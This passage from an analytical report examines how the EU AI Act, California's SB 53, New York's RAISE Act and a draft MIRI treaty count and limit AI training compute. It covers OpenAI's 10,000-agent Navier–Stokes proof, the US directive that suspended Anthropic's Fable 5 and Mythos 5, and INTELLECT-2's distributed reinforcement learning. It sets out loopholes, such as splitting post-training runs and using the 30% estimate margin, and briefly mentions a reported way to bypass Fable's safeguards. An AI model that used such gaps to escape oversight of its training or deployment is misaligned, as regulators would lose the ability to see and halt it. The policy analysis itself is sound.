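Scaffolding can also raise capability without changing the weights. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* estimates that such improvements cost less than 1% as much as the equivalent extra training. It is also the source of the 5- to 20-fold estimate that Heim and Koessler cited. In the later comparison by writers from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, o3 clearly performed better with tools than without them.

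How much tools help depends on the test. With Python, o3 scored 98.4% on AIME 2025, according to OpenAI's *Introducing o3 and o4 mini*. The smaller o4-mini scored 99.5% with Python and, as AiNews reported, 92.7% without it, so it made more than 90% fewer errors with the tool. On Humanity's Last Exam, Python and web browsing together raised o4-mini's score only from 14.3% to 17.7%. OpenAI warns against comparing scores with tools to scores without them, since a computer makes the AIME easier. That is sensible advice for ranking models, but someone deciding whether to stop a system needs to know what it can do with the tools it will have.

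The largest public example of combining inference and scaffolding is OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, nobody knew whether smooth three-dimensional flow could break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how its agents proved that it can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

OpenAI had been training a new internal model since 28 August. On 1 September its researchers heard rumours that someone had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous maths questions, and they put agents to work on all the open ones. The agents could run code and read a saved copy of the internet. They worked in groups whose members could message one another, and different groups tried to prove different versions of a problem.

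Nearly 100 agents first solved a related problem, about the Euler equations for fluids without viscosity, in about 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. It encouraged the groups to try different approaches, and used its coding tool Codex to collect the most useful ideas and pass them between groups. The successful group had about 10,000 agents running at once. It found the proof about 88 hours after the first agents started, and GPT-6 Astra spent another 17 hours rewriting the proof so that the proof checker Lean could verify it. The work on Navier–Stokes used 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion output tokens. OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

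The model was also new, so this result may not be due to extra inference alone. OpenAI describes the model as "significantly more capable than GPT‑6 Astra", and replaced it with a further trained version while the agents were working. Separating the effect of the model from that of inference would require at least four runs, with the old and new models each tried with a few agents and with 10,000. OpenAI has published only the run with the new model and 10,000 agents. The Euler result suggests that the new model could do a lot with 100 agents, but that was a different problem, and there is no matching attempt by GPT-6 Astra.

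Even those four runs might not show what percentage of the result came from the better model and what percentage from the extra inference. If only the new model with 10,000 agents succeeded, both would have been necessary, and there would be no sensible way to split the success between them. AISI's results make that kind of interaction likely, since better models also gained more from larger budgets.

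OpenAI's researchers also contributed by choosing which problem to concentrate on and deciding when to share ideas between groups. They began with the rumour that such problems were solvable, which turned out to concern work by the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. Scientific American reports that the pair had spent about a year developing other mathematicians' method with help from Anthropic's models, and had solved a version of the Euler problem by 15 August. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw this work before its release. It cannot rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of OpenAI's products helped improve its models, but considers this unlikely.

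A pretraining ban might have prevented the result if the internal model had a new base, but OpenAI has not disclosed whether it did. The ban would not have restricted the 88 hours of inference. OpenAI has not published the model's size, but even with a trillion active parameters, writing 130 billion tokens would take 2 × 10^12 × 1.3 × 10^11 = 2.6 × 10^23 FLOP. That is under 3% of the EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold for training. The agents also used compute to read documents and messages, but reaching the threshold would take almost 40 times the compute used for writing.

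OpenAI could have halted the work at any time by shutting down the agents. An outsider would have had trouble noticing the work, because a service that gives 500 million answers a day, each 10,000 tokens long, writes 130 billion tokens in less than 40 minutes.

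## What the European, Californian and New York laws count as training

A ban on pretraining would have to define the training it covers, and it could borrow a definition from three existing laws. The EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act each set a compute threshold above which a developer takes on extra duties, though none of them bans training above it. All three count compute from both pretraining and post-training toward the threshold, so a developer can't avoid the duties just by moving compute from one stage to the other.

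| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations |
| Fine-tuning | Counts, by name | Counts, by name | Counts, by name |
| RL | Counts, but not by name | Counts, by name | Counts, by name |
| Generating synthetic data | Counts, unless the data are public | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Start date | Duties August 2025, fines August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

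### How each law adds up compute

The EU's AI Act counts the "cumulative" computation used for training. An explanatory recital gives pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning as examples. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add the general rule that a provider should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, especially compute that directly contributes to changing its weights. RL changes the weights, so it counts even though the guidelines don't mention it.

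The attempts that a model writes during RL probably count too, because they are synthetic data that are not public. A provider that trains on such data must include the compute used to generate them, even for examples it discarded. If it generates 100 samples and keeps the best ten, it must count the compute for all 100.

The EU total also never resets, because the Commission treats everything a provider does to a model after the large pretraining run as part of the same model's lifecycle. A company that ran RL on its own two-year-old base model would add to the old total. The Commission will base its enforcement on these guidelines, though they are not binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

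SB 53 is more explicit about RL. Its compute total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, RL or other material modification by the developer. New York's law follows this definition. The version its legislature passed in June 2025 also covered models distilled from a frontier model, if the distillation cost more than $5 million, and forbade developers to deploy a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December on condition that the legislature amend it, and the amendments of early 2026 brought it close to California's law. They dropped the ban on deployment but kept the figure of 10^26.

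The European Commission's *Article 51*, which gives the legal text as of 27 July 2026, still sets the EU's figure at 10^25. The Commission can change the number without new legislation, and France and Germany have pushed for a higher one to spare local firms, according to Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that by April 2026 the Commission had not committed to an update, although tens of models were about to pass the threshold. California's Department of Technology must review that state's definitions every year from 2027, but it can only recommend changes.

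The American threshold may already be too high to cover many of the best models. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models fall below it by the company's own count. If that count follows SB 53's rules, those models are not "frontier models" under Californian law. A company with one model above the threshold would still have to meet the duties that apply to developers as a whole.

### What a developer has to do above the threshold

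In the EU, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model has crossed or will cross the threshold. It then has to evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights against theft. The provider can argue that its model is not among the most advanced and should be exempt, but the duties apply while the Commission considers the argument. Safeguards don't count as grounds for an exemption, because the Commission regards them as managing the risk rather than showing that there is none.

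SB 53 requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model, and to report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and regularly send the office summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. New York's law imposes similar duties but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident.

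A developer can meet all these duties without interrupting a training run.

### A model that crosses the EU line during RL

Suppose a company pretrains a base model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and then gives it RL worth 3 × 10^24 FLOP. The total is

8 × 10^24 + 3 × 10^24 = 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP

The model crosses the EU threshold two thirds of the way through reinforcement learning. An inspector who looked only at pretraining would see a run 20% below the threshold.

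The company's plans determine when the Commission finds out. Providers are supposed to estimate the cumulative total before the large pretraining run begins. If the company already intended to do this much RL, the two weeks start then, and the Commission learns of the model long before it crosses the threshold. If the company decides on the RL only after seeing the base model, the two weeks start with that decision. At the speeds Epoch AI assumes for RL, 10,000 H800 chips would need 18 to 70 days for the run, so the notice would arrive while it was in progress. With 100,000 chips, the run would take two to seven days and could finish before the notice was due.

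Even an honest company might not notify, because the guidelines accept any estimate that the company believes is accurate within 30%. That margin is almost as large as the whole RL run. An estimate of 8.5 × 10^24 FLOP would be within 30% of the true total but well below the threshold.

The Commission has few ways to discover for itself that a model has crossed the compute threshold. It can request information and evaluate models, and a panel of independent scientists can alert it to a model that seems dangerous. It can then designate the model as a systemic risk regardless of its FLOP count. But outside scientists would have little evidence before the model was in use. Andrš (2026) warns in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that unreleased models may still fall under the Act. The guidelines treat a model as on the market if, for example, a company uses it internally for work essential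 to a service it sells.

California would learn even later, because a developer whose model passed 10^26 FLOP during RL would have no duty to announce it then. The first public sign might be the transparency report at deployment.

### When another company does the RL

The EU counts differently if one company trains the base model and another modifies it. The second company normally becomes responsible as a provider only if its modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the base model above, that is

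8 × 10^24 ÷ 3 ≈ 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP

An outside company that added 3 × 10^24 FLOP of RL would therefore become a provider. It would also have to count the compute used to produce the weights it started from, which would put its model over 10^25 FLOP.

If the same company used only 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, the combined total would still be 1.05 × 10^25, but the company would not meet the one-third test. The original developer's total would remain at 8 × 10^24, so neither would ordinarily have to notify anyone. The Commission calls the one-third test indicative, so it could still hold the second company responsible if the model had changed significantly.

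R1-Zero is evidence against the test's assumption that it takes a modification of roughly this size to change a model significantly. If another company had done the same RL on V3's published weights, it would have transformed the model's mathematical ability using far less than a third of V3's training compute. The European Commission's *General FAQ* presents the high limit as support for innovation, since it spares most companies that fine-tune a model from a provider's obligations. The guidelines acknowledge that few modifications now reach the limit and describe the test as forward-looking.

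### What a plain sum leaves out

Writers from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind object that a simple total treats every FLOP as equally useful. RL has recently added much more capability per FLOP than pretraining. If the company in the example had spent all 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP on pretraining, its model would be over the EU threshold. With 9 × 10^24 FLOP of pretraining and 0.5 × 10^24 of RL, the model would be under the threshold but probably much better at mathematics.

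A law could give RL extra weight in the total, but nobody knows how much weight would be right. Estimates of how much additional RL improves a model differ widely, and the improvement shrinks as the model approaches its ceiling. A fixed multiplier that suited o1 would probably be wrong for a model that had already received a lot of RL.

The total also leaves out some of the work that makes a model capable, such as training the teacher model for distillation. The Epoch AI and DeepMind writers cite DistilBERT as an early example, which kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the training compute. They argue that current policies typically count only the student's training. The EU guidelines also count the compute the teacher uses to generate non-public training data, but they explicitly exclude the compute used to train the teacher.

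This exclusion might decide whether DeepSeek-V4 crosses the EU threshold, because its pretraining alone comes close. Under the guidelines, the specialist models that DeepSeek distilled into V4 appear to be "parent models", so DeepSeek could leave their training out of V4's total. It would have had to include that training if it had combined the specialists by averaging their weights.

Counting a teacher model's training compute in full would cause a different problem, because a small, cheap model distilled from a company's flagship would be assigned all of the flagship's compute even if it was far less capable.

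The guidelines also exclude the training of reward models. OpenAI researchers credited reward models and a "universal verifier" with helping their system win a gold medal at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, according to the same writers. Other computation is hard to classify. For instance, the Chinese model Kimi K2 was trained in practice environments that other models had created, with tools, tasks and marking schemes.

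### Proposed repairs

Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, propose changes to both the EU threshold and the reporting threshold of 10^26 in President Biden's Executive Order 14110:

- The United States should count fine-tuning once it exceeds 15% of the original training compute.
- For models built by reusing another model, including through distillation, regulators should assume that the developer saved up to ten times the compute.
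- If a developer enlarges an existing model instead of training a new one, they should allow for a saving of 20 to 76%.
- They should take inference into account. Two to three orders of magnitude above the usual amount would be worth about two orders of training compute. In mathematics and programming, five to six orders would be worth three to four.

The 15% rule comes from research on ordinary fine-tuning, which found a performance gain of about 2% at roughly that level. The rule would not have counted the RL that produced R1-Zero. California and the EU avoid this problem because they set no minimum, at least when the original developer does the work. The vetoed Californian bill SB 1047 set an absolute threshold for modifications. Fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million, would have created a new covered model.

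The allowance for reused models addresses distillation more directly. A student model trained with 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP could count as 1.5 × 10^25 and exceed the EU threshold. But Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that their estimates come from experiments designed for other purposes. A developer whose model saved only half as much could reasonably object to a tenfold multiplier.

Counting inference would be a larger change to the law. Ansari's *Beyond Training* found in September 2026 that the EU threshold, the revoked US order and the UK's emerging code attached no obligation to inference. The California and New York thresholds also count only training.

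Developers still have duties once a model is in use. The EU requires providers to manage systemic risk for as long as the model exists, and California requires the largest developers to deal with risks from internal use. But running a model for longer can't bring it under these laws. A company could put 10,000 copies of a model below the threshold to work on one problem without using any compute that counts. OpenAI used that many copies of a model of undisclosed size for the Navier–Stokes proof.

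### Who can order a halt

The Commission has the strongest powers under the three laws, and it has been able to use them since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate a model, require the provider to reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability in the EU, or have it recalled. The maximum fine is 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

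These powers apply to the European market. The Act does not expressly allow the Commission to stop a training run, and a company that withdrew its model from Europe could keep training it. The Commission might argue that pausing training was necessary to reduce a serious systemic risk, but that would stretch powers written mainly for models on the market.

The EU's voluntary code of practice comes closer to a stop requirement. Companies that sign its safety chapter promise to continue developing, releasing or using a model only if they find its systemic risks acceptable. The companies judge this themselves, while the Commission monitors whether they follow the code.

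In California and New York, the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a violation, or up to $3 million for a repeat violation in New York. Neither law creates a power to halt training or use. SB 1047, a California bill, would have required developers to be able to shut down the training of a covered model and every copy they controlled, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

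### The order that switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the US government halted the use of two frontier models without relying on any compute threshold. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that on 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic by letter that it needed a licence to export or transfer its Mythos and Fable models, or to give any foreign national access to them. The access restriction covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the department had sent the letter.

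Anthropic received the directive at 5:21 p.m. The same day, it announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it was disabling Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all customers because it could not otherwise be sure of complying. Its other models stayed available.

The government and Anthropic described the danger differently. The Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might deploy the models. Anthropic understood that officials were worried about a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. It replied that the technique had exposed only minor software flaws, which other public models could also find. It supported giving the government power to block unsafe deployments, but only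 through a transparent process set out in law.

Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely legal basis for the directive. The department had often used private letters under that law to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but never so broadly. About three weeks later, it withdrew the controls. techpartner.news' *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks and to work with the government on protocols for future models. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls.

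The order restricted access to finished models, so Anthropic could still train new ones or continue post-training, but foreign staff could not work on the two restricted models. In August it released Fable 5.1, and little of the improvement over Fable 5 came from pretraining. The shutdown was quick because customers used the models through services that Anthropic could cut off. Cutting off services would not have worked for an open-weight model such as R1.

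## A draft treaty with a separate limit on post-training

The European and American laws count post-training toward a total, but a developer who passes the total can keep training. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that would forbid training above fixed limits, with a lower limit for post-training. The four researchers, who work at the research institute MIRI, think artificial superintelligence could lead to human extinction. By superintelligence they mean AI substantially smarter than people at every cognitive task. They want to halt progress towards it until somebody can build it safely, which they say could take decades.

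The United States and China would lead the agreement through an Executive Council on which each has a veto. A Coalition Technical Body would run it from day to day. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for this does not exist yet.

### The three limits

| Limit | Amount | What the draft requires above it |
|---|---|---|
| Monitored Threshold | 10^22 FLOP | The developer must declare the run and get approval before starting |
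| Strict Post-training Threshold | 10^23 FLOP | No post-training run |
| Strict Threshold | 10^24 FLOP | No training run of any kind |

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it, so they limit training compute instead. They set the highest limit at 10^24 FLOP because they do not expect a model trained with that much compute to be dangerous with 2025 algorithms, and they wanted some margin in case algorithms improve. The limit is strict enough to rule out some existing models. DeepSeek used about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to pretrain V3, and OpenAI used about 5 × 10^24 on gpt-oss-120b, which it released for free. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* estimates that a run at the limit would cost around a million dollars.

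The lowest limit is meant not to affect ordinary users. Sixteen H100 chips, which together cost around $500,000 in 2025, need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP, so a hobbyist is unlikely to exceed it by accident. Models trained with that much compute had so far seemed harmless. Monitoring the runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would also show the technical body how much capability a given amount of compute produced, so that it could lower the limits if necessary.

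The post-training limit deals with models that already exist. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP and had published the weights of many of them. According to the commentary, no treaty could stop people from running those copies, but it could stop large modifications. Existing models would therefore stay in use, and their owners could still post-train them with up to 10^23 FLOP. The commentary gives no calculation for the 10^23 figure.

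The draft also addresses some of the difficulties in telling pretraining from post-training by treating any further training of a model that predates the agreement as post-training, including midtraining on new data. A developer with a half-finished base model presumably could not use another 10^24 FLOP to continue pretraining it, because the lower limit of 10^23 FLOP would apply. That is about 1% of the compute originally used to pretrain a model the size of DeepSeek-V4.

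For any run above 10^22 FLOP, a developer would have to show the technical body its training code, its data and an estimate of the compute. American and Chinese inspectors at the data centre would then both have to approve the run in writing. The technical body could ask for saved weights during training, and could pause the run, or a whole class of runs, if it saw worrying capabilities or behaviour. This power is more direct than any in the European or American laws, because the technical body could interrupt an RL run over what the model was doing, even if the run was well under the FLOP limit. Below 10^22 FLOP, developers would need no approval and no one would monitor their runs.

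### Whether the limit would have stopped DeepSeek-R1

Scher and colleagues put DeepSeek-R1's total training compute at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. If s is the ratio of RL to pretraining, the RL took

4 × 10^24 × s ÷ (1 + s)

If the RL took one fifth as much compute as pretraining, as Epoch AI first estimated, it used 6.7 × 10^23 FLOP, almost seven times the post-training limit. If it took one twentieth as much, it used 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP, still nearly double the limit. The RL stays within the limit only if it took less than about 2.6% as much compute as pretraining.

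The one treaty draft written to limit post-training would probably have allowed R1-Zero's training run, the best-documented example of post-training turning a base model into a reasoning model. R1-Zero's reinforcement learning (RL) took between 1.8 × 10^22 and 7.2 × 10^22 FLOP, judging by DeepSeek's reported chip time, or only 6.3 × 10^21, judging by the disclosed number of attempts. Adding R1's later stages brings the total to at most about 10^23 FLOP, and DeepSeek did those stages as separate runs. On the lowest estimate, R1-Zero's run would not have needed approval.

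An inspector who looked only at chip time could easily have concluded that R1-Zero's RL exceeded the limit, because it used 3.8% as much chip time as V3's pretraining and the cutoff is 2.6%. The run falls below the limit only after adjusting for how slowly chips run during RL.

At the speeds Epoch AI assumes for RL, 10^23 FLOP takes 140,000 to 560,000 chip-hours on H100s or H800s. DeepSeek's 512 chips could have run for 11 to 46 days before reaching the limit, compared with the eight days R1-Zero took. A company with 100,000 chips would reach it in one and a half to six hours.

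The limit is tighter for a larger model doing longer tasks, because each attempt takes more compute. Suppose a model has 10^11 active parameters and writes 30,000 tokens per attempt. At 8 FLOP per parameter per token, the number of attempts it can make is

10^23 ÷ (8 × 10^11 × 30,000) ≈ 4 million

R1-Zero made 5.3 million attempts, most of them much shorter. So a developer could still do useful RL on a frontier model under the treaty, but far less than developers were doing by 2025. A company that pretrained a model with 10^25 FLOP and then used as much again on RL would exceed the limit a hundredfold.

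Unlike the EU's rules, the draft limits each post-training run separately and does not add successive runs together. A developer could finish one run of 9 × 10^22 FLOP and apply for another on the resulting weights. The inspectors could refuse, since either country can withhold approval. But a developer who split the work into runs of 9 × 10^21 FLOP would not need approval. DeepSeek already builds its models from many separate runs, so splitting the work would not be hard. A sentence applying the limit to the combined total would fix this, though the negotiators would then have to decide how much more post-training to allow each existing model.

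The definitions also don't make clear whether the compute used to generate training data counts. It probably does for RL, since the draft covers the whole process that changes the weights, but this is less clear for distillation. Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning, which learned from another model's reasoning, needed less than 10^20 FLOP of RL, a hundredth of the monitoring threshold.

### Why the authors also want to restrict research

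A fixed limit on compute gets weaker as developers learn to do more with the same compute. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued, developers would eventually be able to train a dangerous model on consumer computers, and inspecting data centres would no longer help.

They also worry about a sudden improvement in algorithms. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the necessary compute by a factor of about seven, equivalent to around two years of normal progress. They warn of a new method that makes much better use of fine-tuning or inference. A completely different approach to AI might need few specialised chips.

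The draft therefore restricts four kinds of research:

- methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train;
- ways to train a model across scattered computers or otherwise get round the limits;
- improvements in manufacturing AI chips;
- designs for faster or more efficient chips.

The technical body would ban some of this work and monitor the rest. Research on specific applications, such as diagnosing disease or discovering drugs, would stay legal. Any run above 10^22 FLOP could use only techniques on an approved list, so a new algorithm in the training code would be evidence of forbidden research.

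MIRI's later work suggests the problem is worse than the draft assumes. The threefold figure comes from data up to 2023 and covers only pretraining. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published a month after the treaty, looked at models from 2023 to 2025 and included post-training. It tracked the least compute any model had needed to reach each of several capability levels. That compute fell at a median rate of 16-fold a year, and at a weighted average across levels of 60-fold. For the following year, the paper predicted a fall of about 20-fold, with an 80% chance of something between 2 and 200.

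Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also puts the fall at several-fold a year, and possibly tenfold or more, but cautions that the estimates rest on limited data and doubtful statistical assumptions. It says most of the improvement may come from better data. Reasoning models also complicate the comparison, because some of their score comes from using more inference.

These rates matter because MIRI imagined the agreement taking effect one to two years after publication. The table shows how much compute a developer would have needed in November 2025 to match a later model trained with 10^24 FLOP:

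| Yearly fall in compute needed | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3 × 10^24 | 9 × 10^24 |
| 20-fold | 2 × 10^25 | 4 × 10^26 |
| 60-fold | 6 × 10^25 | 3.6 × 10^27 |

The first of those years ended in November 2026. At the rate MIRI expected, a training run at the treaty's limit could now produce a model that would have needed twice the EU's compute threshold in 2025. After another year at that rate, a developer could match the 2025 frontier without exceeding the limit. The draft addresses this by letting the technical body's director lower the limits immediately in an emergency, though the change expires within 30 days unless the Executive Council agrees to keep it. But the director would need evidence that the limits were too high, and that evidence would come from models somebody had already trained.

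Kaplan attributes most of Anthropic's recent progress to better algorithms, which supports the draft treaty's main point. A treaty that limited compute but not research would leave the main source of that progress unrestricted.

### Objections and replies

The treaty would give up whatever better AI might have done in the meantime. MIRI concedes that a limit set too low would waste a huge amount of value. But it says people would keep the models they have, and the technical body could exempt medical technology, self-driving vehicles and other uses it considered safe, even above 10^24 FLOP. MIRI thinks a 10% chance of extinction would justify losing the remaining benefits. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1%, or expects AI to cure diseases that a narrow medical model would not, has little reason to accept that tradeoff, whatever the treaty's details.

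Another objection is that the numbers are guesses. MIRI acknowledges that adopting them would be "taking a gamble" that 10^24 FLOP is too little to train a superintelligence. No one knows what level of prediction error corresponds to a dangerous ability, and scaling laws assume that algorithms and data stay the same. MIRI compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff, where the sensible thing is to brake.

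Readers of MIRI's explanation on the forum LessWrong criticized the treaty's compute limits as either too low or too high. One said they might seem politically extreme because they are far below the EU's 10^25 and California's 10^26. This reader also thought lawmakers had chosen those higher figures for feasibility rather than safety, and MIRI's side replied that its own analysis had focused on safety. Another reader thought 10^20 FLOP might be enough for superintelligence. One H100 could do that much computation in about 27 hours, so no compute limit could then be enforced, and this reader wanted a plan that did not depend on one. Caution is a good reply to the first reader but not to the second, because if 10^20 FLOP were enough, the treaty would depend entirely on its research ban.

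The treaty also has to deal with countries that don't sign. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but others continued, the next competitor would probably need a couple of years. The draft would deny chips to countries outside the agreement, offer members access to supervised computing, and sanction holdouts. As a last resort, it permits sabotage and military strikes on facilities developing superintelligence. MIRI argues that this could work without universal membership, because only a handful of companies can make advanced chips or the equipment for producing them. It concedes that research outside the coalition could eventually cancel out the coalition's hardware advantage, but expects that to take many years.

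Controlling chips limits pretraining better than it limits post-training. A country outside the agreement could download V3's weights and reach the treaty's post-training limit in a few weeks with 512 chips. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have already taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. The researchers are unsure whether inspectors could find clusters of 1,000 chips, and they expect clusters of fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. The same weakness exists inside the coalition, where owners could keep up to 16 H100s unsupervised.

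The research ban is the most intrusive part of the plan. The authors say that such bans are normally a bad idea, but that there is precedent for them. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made information about nuclear weapons secret by default, even when private researchers discovered it. It is still unsettled whether that is constitutional, because the government dropped the main case before it reached the Supreme Court.

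Enforcement may be a bigger problem than precedent. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ around 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps hundreds are critical. Inspectors could interview them, track their job changes and place auditors in some organisations. But in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence*, a talk on an earlier version of the draft, Scher (2025) called verifying the research ban one of the plan's weak points. He said it would become much harder once AI systems did most of the research, because inspectors would then have to find out whether anyone was running a model to work on AI, which they could not do by tracking a few thousand people.

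Critics also worry that centralised chips and surveillance of researchers would help authoritarian governments. The drafters accept that a government could abuse these powers, but think the present course is worse because it might leave one company's leaders in control of a superintelligence. They suggest safeguards, such as spreading control among several countries, but in less detail than the limits on training.

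### The treaty with and without its post-training clause

Both versions would have prevented V3 if they had taken effect before its pretraining, because DeepSeek used more than three times the limit of 10^24 FLOP. DeepSeek would then have had to build its reasoning model on an older base model.

If the treaty had begun just after V3's pretraining, neither version's FLOP limits would have prevented R1. The inspectors might have refused approval, if the run was large enough to need it. The research ban is more likely to have mattered, since DeepSeek's training recipe was the kind of improvement it is meant to stop. A ban adopted now would come too late for that recipe, because DeepSeek published it in 2025 and MIRI expects monitored runs to be free to use algorithms that predate the agreement.

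The clause makes more difference to the large RL runs that came later. Without it, post-training runs would still have to stay below 10^24 FLOP, because the draft's definition of a training run includes RL and fine-tuning. That limit is ten times the one in the clause, and OpenAI increased RL by the same factor between o1 and o3. A treaty that covered only pretraining would not limit RL. If Ivanov's estimate for open-weight models applied to the leading companies, roughly half of the usual progress could continue under such a treaty.

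If the treaty began now, OpenAI would keep Astra, Anthropic would keep Fable 5.2, and both would keep their stronger unreleased models. Each company could post-train those models in runs of up to 10^23 FLOP. They could also run them on permitted work for as long as they liked, because the draft mainly controls training. Ruiloba Portilla, who tested inference scaling against these limits, thinks training thresholds remain workable. But according to the draft, once a model could cause a catastrophe simply by running, governments would have to control inference as well, by more invasive means. Its assessment in August 2025 was that existing models did not obviously seem capable of advancing the development of superintelligence through inference. A year later, OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem in 88 hours.

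## INTELLECT-2 and the problem of recognising a reinforcement-learning run

The draft treaty would let companies keep using existing models but limit how much further they could train them. Its inspectors would therefore have to work out whether a data centre's chips were running a model for customers or training it. Pretraining is fairly easy to recognise, but RL is harder because the model spends most of an RL run answering questions, just as it does for customers.

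In 2025 the company Prime Intellect completed a reinforcement-learning run that looked very little like conventional training. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company trained a 32-billion-parameter model partly on computers that volunteers around the world had connected over the internet.

### How INTELLECT-2 divided the work

Prime Intellect started from QwQ-32B, an open-weight reasoning model that had already been through RL. The team collected 285,000 tasks, about nine tenths of them in mathematics and the rest in programming, whose answers a program could check. Each step of the run went like this:

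1. Volunteers' machines downloaded recent weights and used them to write attempts. A step needed 4,096 of them, 16 for each of 256 questions.
2. Other machines checked a sample of the attempts, to make sure that the volunteers had used the right model and the assigned questions.
3. A central cluster, which Prime Intellect trusted, trained on the accepted attempts and updated the weights eight times.
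4. Relay servers sent the new weights out to the volunteers.

The weights were 62 gigabytes and took 14 minutes on average to reach all the machines. That is about 590 megabits a second, which a fast home fibre connection can handle. The central cluster took about 22 minutes per step, so it sent out new weights roughly that often. In the meantime, the volunteers' machines kept generating attempts with weights two or more steps old. In a trial on a smaller model, delays of up to four steps did no harm.

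The gains were modest. After two weeks of experiments, the model's score on the 2024 AIME mathematics contest had risen from 76.6% to 78.8%, and its score on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, from 66.1% to 67.8%. Scores on two other tests changed by half a point or less, and instruction-following got slightly worse. Jaghouar and colleagues think QwQ's earlier RL had left little room for improvement. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, which started from a base model that had no earlier RL, gained 62 points on the same mathematics contest.

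The run was also small. If each attempt had 10,000 tokens, the longest length the team asked for, a step took about

4,096 × 10,000 × 8 × 32 billion ≈ 10^19 FLOP

The INTELLECT-2 run fit at most about 900 steps into two weeks and used roughly 10^22 FLOP, or a few times that if discarded attempts are counted. This is probably below the draft treaty's post-training limit of 10^23 FLOP. A ban on pretraining would not have affected the run, because it started from QwQ, which already existed.

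Anyone with authority over Prime Intellect could still have stopped the INTELLECT-2 run. Volunteers' machines could generate attempts at the training tasks, but only the central cluster could update the weights, so switching it off would have ended the training. The services that registered machines and assigned their work were also centralised, though the company planned to replace them with a peer-to-peer system.

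Prime Intellect did its next large run in one place, over two months on a cluster of 512 H200 chips. *INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025) describes fine-tuning and RL on GLM-4.5-Air's base model, which has 106 billion parameters, 12 billion of them active. The resulting model scored 90.8% on AIME 2024, compared with 84.6% for the version post-trained by Z.ai, the base model's developer. It also led by 69.3% to 61.5% on LiveCodeBench, but by only about one point on GPQA Diamond. Some of that lead came from fine-tuning on reasoning written by a DeepSeek model.

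### Why RL resembles ordinary use

*What Broke & Why* (2026) notes that RL spends most of its running time generating attempts. Yet generating a token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter and training on it takes about 6, so if a model trained once on every token it generated, generation would be only a quarter of the total compute.

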